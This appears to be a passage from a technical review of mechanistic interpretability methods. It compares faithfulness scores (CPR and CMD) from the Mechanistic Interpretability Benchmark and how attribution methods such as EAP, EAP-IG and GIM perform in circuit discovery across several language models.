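*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoids arbitrary constants by using activation patching, which replaces activations with values the model produces on a contrasting prompt. The model produces each of these values individually, but it may not produce them in the combinations tested. In a circuit test, thousands of edges carry values from the contrasting prompt while the rest carry clean values, and that mixture may not occur on any input.

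The test also depends on the contrasting prompt. If that prompt replaces a name in the recipient task with a random one, the test measures only how the model chooses the recipient over a random name.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model perform a task, while others want every component that affects its behaviour, including those that make it worse. The benchmark gives each goal its own score. Both start from

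f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where *m* is the difference between the logits of the clean and contrasting answers, and the empty circuit has every component patched. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for a circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. If the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer, *m* might rise to 8, which gives f = 1.5.

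The earlier comparison of EAP and GIM used the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size, so an *f* of 1.5 raises the CPR. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so an *f* of 1.5 increases the CMD as much as an *f* of 0.5 does. Researchers normally choose edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

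The benchmark joins the results for its ten circuit sizes with straight lines. Because the sizes are unevenly spaced, circuits with at least 20% of the edges determine 85% of either area, and circuits with 1% or less determine under 2%. The small circuits that researchers most hope to understand therefore have little effect on either area. The full model, where *f* is always 1, contributes 0.25 to CPR by itself, which is why random edges score about 0.25.

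A high CPR also doesn't mean that a circuit reproduces the model. A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score 1. Exact patching scored 2.30 on the recipient task in GPT-2, so its circuits must have averaged an *f* of about 2.7 at sizes below 100%. Uniform Gradient Sampling, which learns a mask over the edges to preserve the model's behaviour, scored 0.97 on the same task in Edin and colleagues' comparison.

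The same estimates can score badly on one metric and well on the other. Zhang and Wang found that EAP had a CPR of 0.27 on the recipient task in Qwen2.5, no better than random edges, but a CMD of 0.04, close to the ideal of zero. EAP apparently identified edges that mattered without reliably distinguishing helpful ones from harmful ones.

In Gemma-2-2B, the two scores gave opposite rankings on that task:

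| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.28 | 0.045 |
| EAP-IG | 3.29 | 0.054 |
| HVP, one step | 1.35 | 0.051 |
| HVP, five steps | 2.15 | 0.054 |

EAP-IG, which mixes each edge's effect with its interactions, had by far the best CPR. EAP had the best CMD but the worst CPR. In the other five model–task pairs, five-step HVP did better than both methods on both scores, so the result here isn't typical.

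### Accurate components and good circuits

Exact effects are not the ideal basis for choosing a circuit, because exact patching does not always produce the best one. It produced the best circuit on the recipient task in GPT-2, but EAP-IG and GIM beat it on both Qwen2.5 tasks. On multiple choice, exact patching only equalled EAP, so replacing every estimate with an exact measurement did not improve the circuit.

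GIM is the clearest example of this conflict. It did very well in circuit tests, but for single heads it was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 tasks.

| Test | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the five most important heads, recipient task, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| Share of those five heads found, same task | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| Error for the five most important heads, fact task, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 71.4% |
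| Median error over all heads, Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| CPR, recipient task, GPT-2 (EAP with each gradient) | 1.20 | 2.24 |

GIM is more accurate in the fourth row, which also comes from Zhang and Wang. That test used only 20 prompts, and its result is the median over all heads, most of which have small effects. GIM may therefore improve the many small estimates while distorting the few large ones, although Zhang and Wang don't discuss the discrepancy.

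Scale may explain some of the error. GIM halves the gradient at several points, so it can estimate 0.5 for a head with an exact effect of 1. Choosing edges for a circuit depends on the order of their scores, so shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't change the choice. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because GIM also found fewer of the most important heads.

Zhang and Wang conclude that edge-level and component-level accuracy are separate objectives, and say their result doesn't count against GIM for finding circuits. But the difference between edges and components can't be the main reason the result doesn't count against GIM, because exact patching of single edges is perfectly accurate at the edge level and still had a lower CPR than GIM on both Qwen2.5 tasks.

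Edin and colleagues distinguish between individual and joint effects, which fits the results better. But they admit that it is hard to know which attention scores in deep layers will be affected by a change in an early layer, and therefore which of the two effects to estimate.

Their most direct evidence, which doesn't depend on CPR, comes from the cases they had identified as self-repair. In those cases, GIM's altered softmax estimated the effect of removing the two largest attention scores together more accurately than the ordinary gradient did. This supports the claim that GIM's softmax change approximates joint removal, at least for pairs of scores selected because they compensate for each other.
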